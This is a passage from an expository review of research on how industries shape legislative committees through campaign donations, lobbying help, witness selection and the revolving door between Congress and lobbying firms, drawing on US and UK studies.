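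The study measured what donors paid, not whether leaders then appointed the members those donors wanted. If leaders did, an industry could shape a committee before it met, and the industry's influence would not show up later as members changing their positions.

Chairs have the most direct control over what a committee does. Fouirnaies (2017), in *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable?*, tracked party leaders, committee chairs and ordinary legislators in the 99 state chambers from 1988 to 2012, using more than 45,000 observations. The average legislator received about 1.34% of all industry donations in the chamber. Becoming a committee chair added 0.17 percentage points, or about 20% more money, and becoming a party leader added 0.87 points. Speakers and other presiding officers gained the most, at 1.75 points.

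Chairs gained donations mostly from the industry their committee oversees. Becoming chair raised a legislator's share of that industry's donations by 0.94 percentage points. In the raw averages, this share rose from about 2% to 3.3%, while the legislator's share of other sectors' donations rose only from 1.5% to 1.8%. Energy, transportation, finance and health companies concentrated on the chairs of the committees that oversee them and mostly ignored other chairs.

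The pattern is similar in Congress, though the evidence consists of individual cases. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, became chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in January 2025. Salant (2025), in *PAC donations flow to new committee chairs*, reports that Guthrie's campaign received $1.6 million from PACs in the first nine months of that year, compared with $651,800 in the same months two years earlier. Around 100 of the PACs had never given to him before. Disney's PAC gave to Senator Ted Cruz for the first time after he became chair of the committee that oversees broadcasting.

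In state legislatures, the extra money that party leaders attract almost tripled between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. One explanation is that parties now choose leaders who are good at fundraising. Fouirnaies tested this by counting only donations made between an election and the start of the new term, when few legislators are campaigning. He describes the growth in those weeks as strongly significant, but his estimate is 0.04 percentage points a year with a standard error of 0.03, which is too imprecise to rule out zero growth.

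Parties also expect members to raise money in return for good seats. In *Paying to Play*, Jenkins (2021) found that members of Congress give more to their party and its candidates when they request a place on a prestigious committee, and that the party's steering committee tends to reward them with their first choice. Issue One, a group that campaigns for limits on money in politics, says that House Democrats' campaign arm expects the party's top member on each of four powerful committees, including Energy and Commerce and Financial Services, to raise $1.86 million for it in 2025–26. A member with that target has a strong reason to call the companies the committee oversees.

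### When a member loses a seat

The best evidence of what business donors want comes from members who lose their committee seats involuntarily. When a party does badly in an election, its share of the seats on each committee shrinks, and some members who won reelection have to leave. Political scientists call this committee exile. It depends on how many seats the party lost and how many of its members on that committee returned, which is hard to predict. Exiled members lose the committee seat but keep the same district, party and opinions.

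Powell and Grimmer (2016), in *Money in Exile*, used these removals to track donors in Congress. Industries that a committee oversees redirected their money from the removed members to new committee members from the other party. Partisan groups gave more to the removed members, presumably because those members now needed help to win.

Companies that supported legislators because of shared views would have had little reason to drop them after an election and back replacements from the other party. Powell and Grimmer conclude that business donors want short-term access and expect it to affect policy. That is evidence of motive, which isn't enough to show capture under Carpenter and Moss's test.

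### What donors get from members

A donation makes it easier to get a meeting. In a field experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), a political organization asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told a randomly chosen group of them that the people attending had donated to campaigns. Senior policymakers in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often. Because the group was chosen at random, differences between the offices can't easily explain the result.

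In a plain-language summary, Kalla and Broockman say that these were ordinary donors whom the legislators and their staff didn't already know, and they infer that large donors get meetings much more easily. The experiment tested who gets a meeting, but not whether the meetings changed anyone's mind. It also didn't involve an industry approaching the committee that regulates it.

One would expect a meeting to affect votes, but researchers have mostly failed to find such an effect. Fouirnaies quotes a 2003 review by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, which found that in three out of four cases contributions either had no statistically significant effect on legislation or were associated with less support.

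Richard Hall and Frank Wayman argued in *Buying Time* (1990) that researchers should look for the influence of money in members' committee work rather than in their votes. Members of Congress have far more to do than time to do it, so donors may be paying for effort. A donation might, for example, lead a member who already supports a bill to spend a week negotiating its details in committee, which a count of votes would not show. Hall and Wayman studied participation on three issues in three House committees and found that money mobilized members who already agreed with the donors. Giving to likely opponents had a negligible effect on their participation or reduced it. Three issues are a small sample, though, and donors may give to the members they expect to be most active.

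Kevin Esterling's *Buying Expertise* (2007) makes the related argument that contributions go to committee members who use policy analysis. If so, some of the money supports the work that makes a specialist committee useful to the rest of the chamber, which would make the donations less worrying. But an industry may also prefer knowledgeable members because they understand its arguments.

Having allies on the right committees may matter more than money. *What role do interest groups play in House committees?* reports that groups with more allies on committees were more likely to say they got what they wanted from Congress, while groups' money had no clear relationship with outcomes. Groups may misjudge or exaggerate their own success, however. Parrott's *Interest Representation as a Clash of Unequal Allies* adds that a group is more likely to have allies on its key committee when it can affect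 local jobs and investment, and when its agenda falls largely within a single committee's jurisdiction.

### Whether companies profit

If donations bought favorable policy, a company should be worth more when the candidates it backed win. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, in *Quid Pro Quo?*, tested this partly by comparing firms whose candidates narrowly won with firms whose candidates narrowly lost. Luck decides many very close races, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. The researchers found that firms do not systematically benefit, and they found little evidence that corporate contributions distort policy in firms' favor. They accept that there may be troubling individual cases and other good reasons to regulate campaign finance.

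By contrast, studies of legislators who died suddenly suggest that political connections are valuable to firms. According to *The Value of Corporate Political Connections* (2018), firms that had contributed to a member of Congress who died lost 0.60% of their stock market value on average within a week. For a company worth $10 billion, this would be $60 million, thousands of times more than a typical PAC donation. But the donation is only a sign of a relationship, which could include years of meetings and a plant in the member's district.

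If a political connection's value to a firm came from the legislator's committee seat, connected firms should lose more value when a member with an important seat dies. *Committee assignments and the value of corporate political connections* (2017) estimates that almost all of the value came from legislators' influence beyond their formal committee assignments. This is evidence against the idea that donors profit mainly through committees, though a long-serving member's informal influence may come in good part from the committees they have sat on.

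*Market Power and Political Connections* (Fan and Zhou 2023) also uses committee exile to study the effect of the seat. It treats a publicly traded company as connected to the committee members its PAC had donated to, and compares companies that lost many connections through exile with companies that lost few. Having 10% more connections to important committee members raised a firm's markup, the gap between its prices and its costs, by 0.58 percentage points and its profitability by 0.45 points. The effect was strongest in finance. Better-connected firms also received more government contracts and subsidies, which Fan and Zhou think are probably the main reason for these gains.

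These gains are large for the sums involved, but they may partly reflect the Democrats' loss of the House in 2010. The main wave of exile followed that defeat, so firms that lost many connections were often close to the Democrats. The effect was also stronger among firms that gave mostly to Democrats. Fan and Zhou adjusted for connections to party leaders, but it is hard to separate the loss of a committee seat completely from the loss of a majority. Higher profits also don't prove that the public lost. Fan and Zhou say the effect on welfare is ambiguous, because access could help the government find more productive suppliers.

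### What happens when a donor dies

*Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2024) reverses the sudden-death approach and examines what politicians lose when a donor dies. The version revised in April 2026 covers candidates in US House elections from 2008 to 2018 and the 1,000 largest individual donors in each election cycle, 278 of whom died. The timing of a death has little to do with a candidate's prospects, so changes that follow it are more likely to be due to losing the donor.

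The death of a top donor cut a candidate's chance of winning later elections by about 2.8 percentage points on average, and by more in close races. It also led the winners to vote with their party more often in Congress and sponsor bills on a narrower set of subjects. These changes are consistent with Battaglini and colleagues' reasoning that politicians left alone would concentrate on their party's agenda and their own projects, while donors would draw them toward other subjects.

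While a top donor was alive, about half of the legislators sponsored bills with provisions relevant to at least one company the donor owned. After the donor died, about three-quarters of those legislators stopped. This is suggestive, but legislators often drop subjects from one Congress to the next, so some would have stopped even if the donor had lived.

The amount the donor had given directly didn't explain these effects. The effects were larger for prominent donors, whose deaths also changed how much other people gave, how much outside groups spent and which social circles the politician could reach. Deaths of non-donors with similar ties to the candidate, such as a shared home state, had no significant effect on elections. Battaglini and colleagues conclude that a donation is mainly a visible sign of a much larger relationship. Their study supports the view that big donors influence what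 members work on, but because it covers House candidates in general, it doesn't show that a committee seat makes members more responsive to donors.

### Why donors pay if the returns look so small

The simplest way to reconcile these findings is that donations buy access to members, but that access usually changes little. The small sums fit this explanation, since a company that gives a few thousand dollars to each of several dozen members doesn't need much in return. Roughly 95% of publicly traded US firms have never contributed to a campaign. If a few thousand dollars reliably bought a favorable law, far more of them would give.

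But small sums don't necessarily mean little influence. Legislators may side with an industry because they know it could fund an opponent, so it may not need to donate anything. An industry can also spend in ways that campaign finance records don't show. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues found that companies' charitable giving also follows committee assignments, and they estimate that the politically motivated part of it is 2.5 times as large as annual PAC contributions. A study that looks only at PAC money would treat a company that donates to a committee member's favorite charity as unconnected to that member, and so would understate the difference between connected and unconnected companies. It would also miss the free research and drafting that lobbyists provide.

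Powell and Grimmer showed that industries move their money to whoever takes over the seat. A company that can begin building a relationship with the winner for a few thousand dollars has little reason to care whether its preferred candidate wins. If companies are buying access to the seat rather than the person, that would explain why the election studies found no gain from a narrow win. The losses after sudden deaths don't fit this explanation well, unless relationships with established members take a long time to replace.

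An average across committee members can hide an effect limited to a few of them. Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler compared members of Congress with themselves before and after they gained committee positions, and found that ordinary members gained little influence and that chairs held most of it. If a committee has 40 members and only the chair can deliver anything, a study that averages across the committee will find one-fortieth of the chair's effect, which would be almost impossible to detect. But donors do give more to ordinary members who join. They may be hoping for an amendment, cultivating a future chair or overestimating how much influence a seat carries. Berry and Fowler's earlier work measured influence by the federal money that members brought home, and an insurer may want something different from a committee member.

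Fouirnaies suggests that donors pay for control over which bills advance. If a chair shelves a bill that would cost insurers money, there is no floor vote to count, and share prices probably don't change either, because most bills die in committee and investors expected this one to die too. If chairs do this for donors, studies based on votes have systematically underestimated what contributions buy. So have studies of company value, to the extent that investors take a friendly committee for granted. Fouirnaies presents this as a possibility suggested by his results, since he measured where the money went and not which bills chairs blocked.

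Chairs also have some control over the rules on donations. When states allowed unlimited corporate donations, the share of industry money going to party leaders and committee chairs rose by about 13 percentage points, so the legislators who decide whether a bill to limit donations gets a hearing would lose the most from it.

A direct test would compare what happens, after a committee changes chairs, to bills that matter to the old chair's donors and to similar bills that don't, including bills that never get a hearing. If the donors had been getting results, bills they opposed would start advancing again once the old chair had gone. The researcher would also have to separate the donors' influence from the old chair's own opinions, since a change of chair would remove both.

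## Who supplies committees with information?

By the mid-2000s, interest groups were spending more than a billion dollars a year on lobbying Congress, more than their PAC contributions and independent spending in congressional races combined. Much of that money pays lobbyists to write briefings, draft amendments and count votes for legislators who are short of time. This help, called a legislative subsidy, could tilt a committee toward an industry even if every member were honest and nobody changed their mind.

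### Why lobbyists help their friends

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) try to explain three puzzles about lobbying. Researchers since the 1960s have found that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, though they should focus on undecided legislators if they work by buying votes or changing minds. Contributions also seem too small to buy votes. One careful study estimated that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180. Finally, legislators give plenty of time to think tanks and nonprofits that have no PAC and few voters to offer.

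Hall and Deardorff's explanation starts from the limits on a legislator's time. She has to work at a policy to have much influence on it, but she and her staff can't work on everything she cares about, and she ranks some goals above others. A lobbyist works on only a few issues and knows them well. One senator told a researcher that lobbyists could explain in half an hour what would take him hours to learn.

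Suppose a committee member has 100 hours to divide among her issues and spends 40 on an insurance bill and 60 on everything else. A lobbyist who also supports the bill offers her 25 hours of work. If the lobbyist gives her something finished, such as a speech she had already planned to give, she can spend the time she saves on any issue. In the model she keeps the same balance between her issues, so the insurance bill gets 50 hours in total and her other issues get 75. The lobbyist's 25 hours of work therefore add only 10 hours to the insurance bill.

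Lobbyists can often draw more of a legislator's time to their issue, because most of their help is useful only if her office also works on it. An idea for an amendment, for example, needs a staffer to settle the details and someone to win over colleagues. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant. Suppose a lobbyist offers half an hour of work for every hour the legislator's office spends on an insurance bill. Each hour she spends on insurance then produces an hour and a half of progress, while an hour on any other issue still produces one. If she is fairly willing to trade one issue for another, she will shift time toward insurance.

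| Help from the lobbyist | Her own hours on the bill | Lobbyist's hours | Total work on the bill | Work on her other issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 25 hours, given outright | 25 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Half an hour for each of hers | 50 | 25 | 75 | 50 |

These figures come from Hall and Deardorff's formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 2 and an hour of the lobbyist's work counted as equal to an hour of hers. The elasticity measures how readily she gives up progress on one issue for progress on another. If it were below 1, she would use part of the matched help to get more done on her other issues. In general, if she already gives a share *s* of her time to the issue and the elasticity is *σ*, the first hour of outright help adds *s* hours of progress, and the first hour of matched help adds *s* + *σ*(1 − *s*). For this member, those are 0.4 and 1.6 hours.

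In every row of the table she wants exactly what she wanted before the lobbyist called. The bill has simply had more work.

In the model, opponents get no help, since a lobbyist can't take hours away from them, and undecided members might waste it. Ten hours of outright help produce four extra hours of progress from a member who gives the issue 40% of her time, but only one from a member who gives it 10%. The best targets are therefore committed allies who can get a lot done. Hall and Deardorff point to the leaders of the committee with jurisdiction, who have more professional staff and more control over the agenda. Under their formula, the case for choosing the most committed allies is weaker when help is matched. With an elasticity above 1, each matched hour goes slightly further with a less committed member, though her office will use fewer of them.

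Help given to committee members is also more likely to end up in law. According to figures in *What role do interest groups play in House committees?*, committee members sponsor about 80% of the bills their committee reports. Those bills have about an 80% chance of passing the chamber, compared with 7% for bills in general. The gap exaggerates the advantage of a committee seat, because a reported bill has already survived the stage at which most bills die.

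### How a committee tilts without bribes or persuasion

Suppose ten members of a 30-member committee want looser rules for an industry, ten want stricter ones and ten don't much care. The industry pays for research, drafting and vote counts for its ten allies, and nobody does the same for its critics. The allies arrive at the markup with a dozen finished amendments, supporting expert reports and a list of each wavering colleague's concerns. The critics have two amendments, both drafted late. The ten members in the middle will spend most of the session voting on the industry's ideas, and some will pass. A researcher who compared members' votes before and after the lobbying might find that nobody had changed sides.

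Hall and Deardorff add that lobbyists often try to win over undecided members by helping an allied legislator persuade them. A study that looks for a link between a legislator's votes and her own meetings with lobbyists will therefore underestimate the effect of lobbying. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to persuade a legislator directly only when she doesn't feel strongly, a public vote is coming and the outcome is in doubt. These conditions seldom occur together.

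When lobbyists' help shifts a legislator's attention toward their issues, the harm is hard to see. If a staffer drops what he is doing to work with a lobbyist, the issue that gets neglected is far down a long list of priorities, and neither he nor the member may ever know what it was. Accepting the help poses no ethical test for the member, because she already believed in the cause. Legislators can therefore sincerely say that lobbyists only help them do their jobs, even as constituents without a lobbyist get less of their representative's time.

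Hall and Deardorff also take the opposite view seriously. Legislators can't represent every constituent on every issue, and free help lets them do more. Public interest groups can provide this help as well as companies can, and often have a better reputation for accuracy. But research and lobbyists are expensive. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz (2020), in *Polarized Pluralism*, placed more than 2,600 interest groups on the same ideological scale as members of Congress and found little conservative skew until they weighted the groups by PAC contributions and lobbying spending. A conservative group isn't necessarily an industry group, but the result suggests that free help is more lopsided than a list of organizations would imply.

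Michael Parrott, a political scientist, worked as a fellow for the Democratic minority staff of the House Natural Resources Committee in 2017–18, and his account matches the model closely. The committee's jurisdiction includes oil, gas and mining, but the staff's contact list had no business or trade groups, only likely allies such as environmental organizations and labor unions. Staff checklists included asking friendly groups for possible witnesses as soon as staff heard of a hearing. The groups also polished testimony and sometimes paid for witnesses' travel, which the committee could not afford. A day or two before a hearing, their experts briefed the staff of other members. Some groups supplied opinion polls that had tested which phrases won the most public support.

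This is one fellow's account of one party's staff on one committee. It still bears on capture because it shows that staff get free help from their allies, who can include an industry's critics. The majority's staff, who controlled the agenda, may have relied on very different sources.

### When the industry is the only expert

In Hall and Deardorff's model, a legislator could do the lobbyist's research herself if she had the time. On some subjects she couldn't, because the companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. Nolan McCarty models this situation in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). A legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm, and the agency can learn about the effects of different rules only by watching how the firm regulates itself. The main result is that as the subject becomes more complex, the rules move closer to what the firm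 wants.

The agency can't solve the problem just by being tougher. When its goals differ from the firm's, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself because it fears the agency will use that work against it. The regulators most inclined to distrust the firm may therefore have the least information to learn from.

McCarty's model is about agencies, so applying it to committees takes some inference. A committee can subpoena documents and hear testimony from a company's competitors, former employees and academic critics, so it has more sources than the agency in the model. But committees usually have far fewer staff than the agencies they oversee, and members have many other duties. A company that expects a hostile committee might also avoid studying its own risks closely, since the committee could demand the results.

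Policymakers can sometimes choose an approach that requires less expertise. McCarty's earlier chapter *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013) describes three positions in the debate after the 2007 financial crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up large banks or separate their investment business, opponents wanted the government to stay out, and a middle group wanted to keep the industry's structure and strengthen its regulators. The Dodd-Frank Act mostly followed the middle group. Regulators therefore still had to understand very complicated firms, a job that a simple limit on what banks may do would have made easier.

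### Who testifies

Lobbyists give most of their help in private, but hearings leave a public record. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You 2022) covers 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 and the 755,540 witnesses who appeared at them. Federal officials were the largest group, at 25% of witnesses. Companies, trade associations and farm groups together supplied about 17%, universities and think tanks about 8%, and labor unions 2%. Since 1970, House and Senate rules have let the minority call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing.

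Businesses supplied a relatively larger share of the witnesses before the House committees on agriculture, banking, energy and commerce, and small business. A committee that writes banking law has good reason to hear from bankers, so this pattern need not be a sign of capture, although people do worry about capture in committees like these. Officials dominated the witness lists of the armed services and foreign affairs committees for similar reasons.

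Ban and colleagues found that House committees invited relatively more officials, researchers and individual companies to hearings held without a specific bill, and relatively more trade associations, unions and membership groups to hearings on a bill. They interpret this as a shift from learning about a problem to finding out who will support the solution. Individual companies are thus more prominent while members are still deciding what a law should do than after a bill is written.

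Party politics also affects who testifies. When the House majority and the president came from different parties, officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from universities and think tanks rose by about two points. The drop in officials was concentrated in subjects the president had emphasized in State of the Union speeches. Ban, Park and You argue in their later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, that close competition between the parties gives party leaders and interest groups opportunities to control what Congress hears.

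The change in witnesses could affect the quality of the information. Ban and colleagues measured how often witnesses used words associated with analysis, and found that officials and researchers used them most. But the differences are small. In testimony of average length (1,923 words), an official used about 32 more such words than an ordinary citizen. The measure also doesn't show whether the analysis was right or whom it favored.

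The British figures are similar. Geddes (2018), in *Committee Hearings of the UK Parliament*, counted 3,225 witnesses before 24 House of Commons select committees in 2013–14. Private companies supplied 10.7% and business and trade associations 6.4%, again about 17% in total. In both countries, business provided roughly a third of the witnesses who weren't officials or politicians, although the two studies' categories don't match exactly. Commons select committees can't amend bills, so industries have less to gain from them than from committees in Congress. The similar shares therefore suggest that business gets onto witness lists partly because it is organized and easy to invite, and not only because it pursues powerful committees.

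Almost half of the British company witnesses came from multinationals, 31% from large national firms, and 19% from small and medium-sized firms. Service users and members of the public made up 0.4% of all witnesses. Geddes, who spent 14 weeks in the Commons committee office and drew on 43 interviews, found practical reasons why committees go back to the "usual suspects". Committees often arrange hearings at short notice, want witnesses who perform well in public, and can hear from a whole sector at once by inviting its association. Each committee had about six permanent staff, and some interviewees admitted that they had no time to read the written evidence, so witnesses who appear in person have an advantage over people who only write in.

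Witness lists show who had access to a committee but little about who influenced it. They also cover a shrinking share of what committees learn. The number of witnesses before Congress has fallen to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak, and much of what members once heard in public presumably now reaches them in meetings and emails that leave no public record.

### What Congress lost in 1995

Congress can also produce information itself. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, a support agency that studied new technologies and advised on scientific questions. Only committees could request its reports, and its staff helped them find specialists and choose between experts who disagreed. After winning a majority in the 1994 election, House Republicans eliminated the office's funding in 1995. They also reduced the resources of the other support agencies and made deep cuts in committee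 staff.

Committees did not make up for the loss of the OTA's advice by drawing more of their witnesses from universities and think tanks. Ban and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to compare two House committees that had relied heavily on the OTA with committees that had made little use of it. The Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee requested 55 reports between 1990 and 1995, while the Small Business Committee, in the comparison group, requested one. The share of witnesses from universities and think tanks had followed similar trends in both groups before 1995. Afterwards, it fell by at least 24% at the two committees that had relied on the OTA, and it stayed lower in the following Congresses.

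Researchers had made up only 7.3% of witnesses before the reform, so a 24% drop is less than two percentage points. Only two committees were affected, so anything else that changed there in 1995, such as the interests of a new chair, could have contributed. The result covers researchers, so it doesn't show that companies took their places. But it suggests that a committee needs some experts of its own to find and use outside ones. Ban and colleagues think the two committees may have been unable to make up for losing the OTA because they also lost committee staff, who find and prepare witnesses.

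Staff who depend on outside groups can also misjudge what voters want. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019). They found that staff often misjudged constituents' opinions, and that those who relied more on business groups for information had a more skewed view of those opinions. This is only a correlation, and staff who already assume that voters agree with business may be more likely to seek out business groups. But if the contacts do cause the errors, a member could sincerely believe that she was representing her district while following an industry's account of it.

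### Do specialists depend on industry more or less?

There are good reasons to expect a specialist committee to depend less on industry. Members and staff who have handled a subject for ten years can spot a misleading chart and know which academics to consult. They also deal with the same lobbyists repeatedly. Hall and Deardorff note that lying can ruin a lobbyist on Capitol Hill, and the threat is stronger when the listener can detect the lie. The 1995 evidence is consistent with this, since the committees that lost their advisers also heard from fewer independent researchers.

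But specialization also makes a committee a better place to send help. A member whose only major committee covers one industry may spend 40% of her time on it, compared with 10% for a generalist, and in Hall and Deardorff's model that makes outright help four times as productive. She may also hear from fewer kinds of groups. Many environmental groups follow the Natural Resources Committee, so its members can get free help from industry or environmentalists. But few organizations other than insurers have a reason to follow insurance bills every week, so a committee that handled only insurance would hear mostly from insurers.

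Experience helps committee members judge what companies tell them, but it doesn't give them facts that only the companies have. To get and check those facts, members need the power to demand documents, staff who can interpret them, and sources outside the industry who know enough to contradict it. A committee with a narrow subject and few analysts of its own may come to know an industry's arguments better without getting any better at checking them.

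## Do later careers in lobbying change how members and staff behave?

Many lobbyists used to work for the legislators they now lobby. Of the people on the congressional payroll between 2001 and 2014, 4,520 later registered as lobbyists. The revolving door, in which people move between government jobs and work for the interests they dealt with in those jobs, could help an industry in two ways. Former insiders may sell their contacts, which makes it easier for paying clients to get a hearing. People still in government may also act differently because they hope to work for those interests later. The evidence that clients pay for contacts is much stronger than the evidence that job prospects change decisions.

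### Do clients pay for contacts?

A former aide offers clients connections as well as knowledge of a subject and of how bills move. To tell which one clients pay for, researchers look for events that change only one. When a senator leaves office, for example, a former aide loses a connection but keeps her knowledge. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that former Senate staffers working as lobbyists lost substantial revenue when their senator left office, as Ban, Palmer and Schneer recount in *From the Halls of Congress to K Street*. This suggests that clients pay at least partly for connections. The main threat to this inference is that a senator may leave during a bad year for the whole party, which would cut the income of every lobbyist with ties to it.

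McCrain (2018), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections*, matched lobbying disclosures with staff employment histories and found that former staffers are worth more as lobbyists mainly because of their ties to former coworkers on Capitol Hill. In *Cashing In On Connections*, a summary of the working paper, McCrain estimates that these ties are worth hundreds of thousands of additional dollars, depending on whom the lobbyist knows. People with many such ties may also be more able or experienced, which would explain some of the difference in value.

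When a lobbyist moves in the other direction, from a firm into government, the firm loses that person's expertise and gains a contact. Egerod and McCrain found that lobbying firms' revenue rose by 36%, or about $320,000 a year, after such a move. Contacts in congressional offices were worth more than contacts in executive agencies, and the firms offered them to existing clients as a premium service. Some of these firms may have been growing anyway, for example because their party had just won power, but the expertise they lost can't explain the increase.

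The most direct evidence on committees comes from Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* They used federal lobbying reports from 1999 to 2008, which name about 37,000 lobbyists and the subjects each one worked on. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a legislator if the lobbyist had personally donated to that legislator's campaign. They then examined what happened when legislators changed committees. Lobbyists should follow the legislator to new subjects if they mainly sell access, but stay with their subject and find new legislators if they mainly sell knowledge of it.

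When a member moved to a committee with a new subject, lobbyists connected to that member were more likely than unconnected ones to take up the subject too. The overlap in new subjects was 17% to 77% higher for connected lobbyists, depending on how strictly the comparison groups were matched. Only lobbyists from the member's own party did this, and generalists did so more than specialists. Similarly, lobbyists who had donated to the campaigns of newly elected members began working on the subjects of whichever committees those members joined.

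Donations are an imperfect measure of relationships between lobbyists and legislators. Bertrand and colleagues' donation data picked up only about 40% of the pairs in which the lobbyist had once worked for the legislator. A donation might also be an attempt to buy a relationship with someone who has just become important, but the researchers found no systematic sign that lobbyists donated more to members who gained better committee seats. Industry donations, by contrast, do follow committee seats in state legislatures. Something else, such as a shared client, could still have drawn both the lobbyist and the legislator to the new subject.

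### Contacts, expertise and specialist committees

Bertrand and colleagues also compared what clients paid for contacts and for expertise. The average lobbying report from an outside firm was worth $63,200. Other things equal, a report cost 8–10% more if its team included someone connected to a legislator who handled the subject, and 3–5% more if it included a specialist in the subject. They estimated that a connection was worth more than $116,000 a year per lobbyist. When they estimated what individual lobbyists added, clients paid roughly 6–10% more for people with at least five connections, but not clearly more for specialists.

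Most of a legislator's connected lobbyists share her party, but she is more willing to deal with the other party's lobbyists if they are specialists. Among generalists connected to a given politician, 17% came from the opposite party, and the share was about nine points higher among specialists. This suggests that legislators were seeking information, since advice is more informative when it comes from people with opposing biases, as on a committee of mixed views. However, opposite-party specialists made up only 7.6% of the average legislator's connected lobbyists, compared with 59.1% for same-party generalists.

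A specialist committee could raise the price that lobbyists charge for their connections to its members. Suppose five committees share the laws on banking equally. A lobbyist who used to work for a member of one of them can offer a bank a friendly hearing on a fifth of its business with that chamber. If a single committee takes over all the banking laws, the same connection covers everything the bank wants from the chamber. Every other bank now needs access to the same few dozen members and their staff, so more clients compete to hire the people who know them. The connection also stays valuable for longer if members remain on the committee for many years.

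An aide who spends ten years on a banking committee learns a great deal about banking, and clients may be paying for that knowledge. Specialization would then make both her knowledge and her friendships more valuable. Former insiders are also capable people in general. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026) found in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* that state legislators who became lobbyists were more likely than others to have an advanced degree and to have attended a selective college.

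Contacts and expertise can also depend on each other. The Republican leader John Boehner argued in 2006 that without long-standing relationships, members couldn't tell an honest lobbyist from a dishonest one. If he was right, contacts benefit Congress by making expert advice believable, but an expert without a contact in the office may be ignored even if her advice is better. Bertrand and colleagues also found that lobbyists with a background in either party were about five percentage points less likely to specialize in a subject, which suggests that many political insiders sell something other than technical knowledge.

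Former staff therefore seem to be valued mostly for whom they know, and less for their expertise. That makes access unequal, but it doesn't show that committees then decide differently, because what clients pay depends on what they expect from a contact, and they can be wrong.

### What staff do before they leave

In *Exit Strategy*, Shepherd and You (2019) studied whether the prospect of a lobbying job affects congressional staff while they still work for Congress. They linked payroll records for 2001 to 2014 with lobbying registrations and counted the future lobbyists in each member's office. The average House member had 1.7 at a time, and the average senator had 4.1. Committee chairs had more through their committees. Among chairs they could link to committee staff, the average was 6.0 in the House and 8.2 in the Senate.

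They then compared each member's output in periods with more and fewer future lobbyists on staff. When House members had more future lobbyists on staff, they sponsored more bills and had higher legislative effectiveness scores, which measure how far a member's bills advance. They also sponsored more bills on health, the environment and domestic commerce, which are popular subjects with lobbying clients. None of these patterns held in the Senate.

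The article's estimate implies that a typical increase in the number of future lobbyists raised a member's effectiveness score by about 1%, not the 20% the article reports. The analysis uses the logarithm of the score, so the gain is roughly the coefficient, 0.0317, times the typical increase of 0.34 staffers. The direction may be right, but the effect looks very small.

The main problem with this inference is that Shepherd and You identified future lobbyists with hindsight. Lobbying firms may have hired these people because their offices were already productive. To check, Shepherd and You looked at staffers who had to leave because their member lost, died, resigned in a scandal or ran for another office. These staffers couldn't plan their exit, and their last term showed no extra output. That supports the idea that staff work harder when they are preparing to leave. But the test is weaker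 than it looks, because a member who is fighting a scandal or campaigning for governor probably sponsors fewer bills anyway.

Extra effort is not obviously bad for the public, since a staffer who wants to impress lobbying firms may do so by getting good bills passed. The concern is which bills get the effort. Data on the bills' subjects can't show whether they helped the industry, because a health care bill may cost hospitals money or save them money.

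The evidence on access is more worrying. Lobbyists for foreign governments, unlike those for domestic clients, have to report each contact with Congress. Using these reports for 2007 to 2010, Shepherd and You found that House offices had more contact with lobbying firms if they employed someone who later went to work for such a firm. The increase was about twice as large for contacts with staff as for contacts with members, as one would expect if the staff were arranging them. A similar but much smaller pattern appeared in the Senate. Foreign governments are unusual clients, although 61 of the 93 lobbying firms also had domestic clients. The contacts may have led to the jobs simply because staffers and lobbyists got to know each other, without the staffers having planned it.

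### What members do before they leave

Former members can earn large sums. Evan Bayh, a Democratic senator from Indiana, left office after the 2010 election and joined several corporate boards. When he ran for the Senate again in 2016, his disclosures showed that he had earned more than $6 million in 2015 and 2016.

The effect of lobbying prospects on members is hard to study because nobody records the job offers they turn down. *The Lure of the Private Sector* (Egerod 2022) estimates senators' prospects from the success of similar former colleagues. It groups senators by their earlier careers and, separately, by their committee assignments, then measures the average value of the lobbying contracts that former senators in each group worked on. When contracts become more valuable for former senators who had been lawyers, for example, a sitting senator who used to be a lawyer can expect to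 do better too.

His data covered 205 senators, 56 of whom left for jobs with companies, lobbying firms or other organized interests. An increase of $91,000 in a group's average contract raised the chance that a sitting senator would leave for such a job by 3.7 percentage points when he grouped senators by career, and by 2.5 points when he grouped them by committee. Both effects are large compared with the average chance of about 4.7% per two-year Congress. In the House, the same increase raised the chance of leaving to lobby by 1 to 3.5 points.

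Two further results support Egerod's explanation. Senators who retired from work did not respond to the contracts. Neither did senators who were due a more generous pension before the next election, presumably because they had a reason to stay. The main threat to his explanation is that a political change, such as a new majority, could raise the value of some groups' contracts and also make their members more likely to leave. The results mostly held when Egerod allowed for separate trends by group and party, but they rest on few departures and disappeared when he used the total value of a group's contracts instead of the average. He argues that the total is a poor measure of demand.

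The senators most drawn to private jobs had sponsored few bills and concentrated on a narrow set of subjects. If that finding is right, the revolving door may take some specialists away from committees and leave the committees more dependent on outside expertise. In the House, private jobs seemed to attract the least wealthy members most, although Egerod calls that evidence preliminary.

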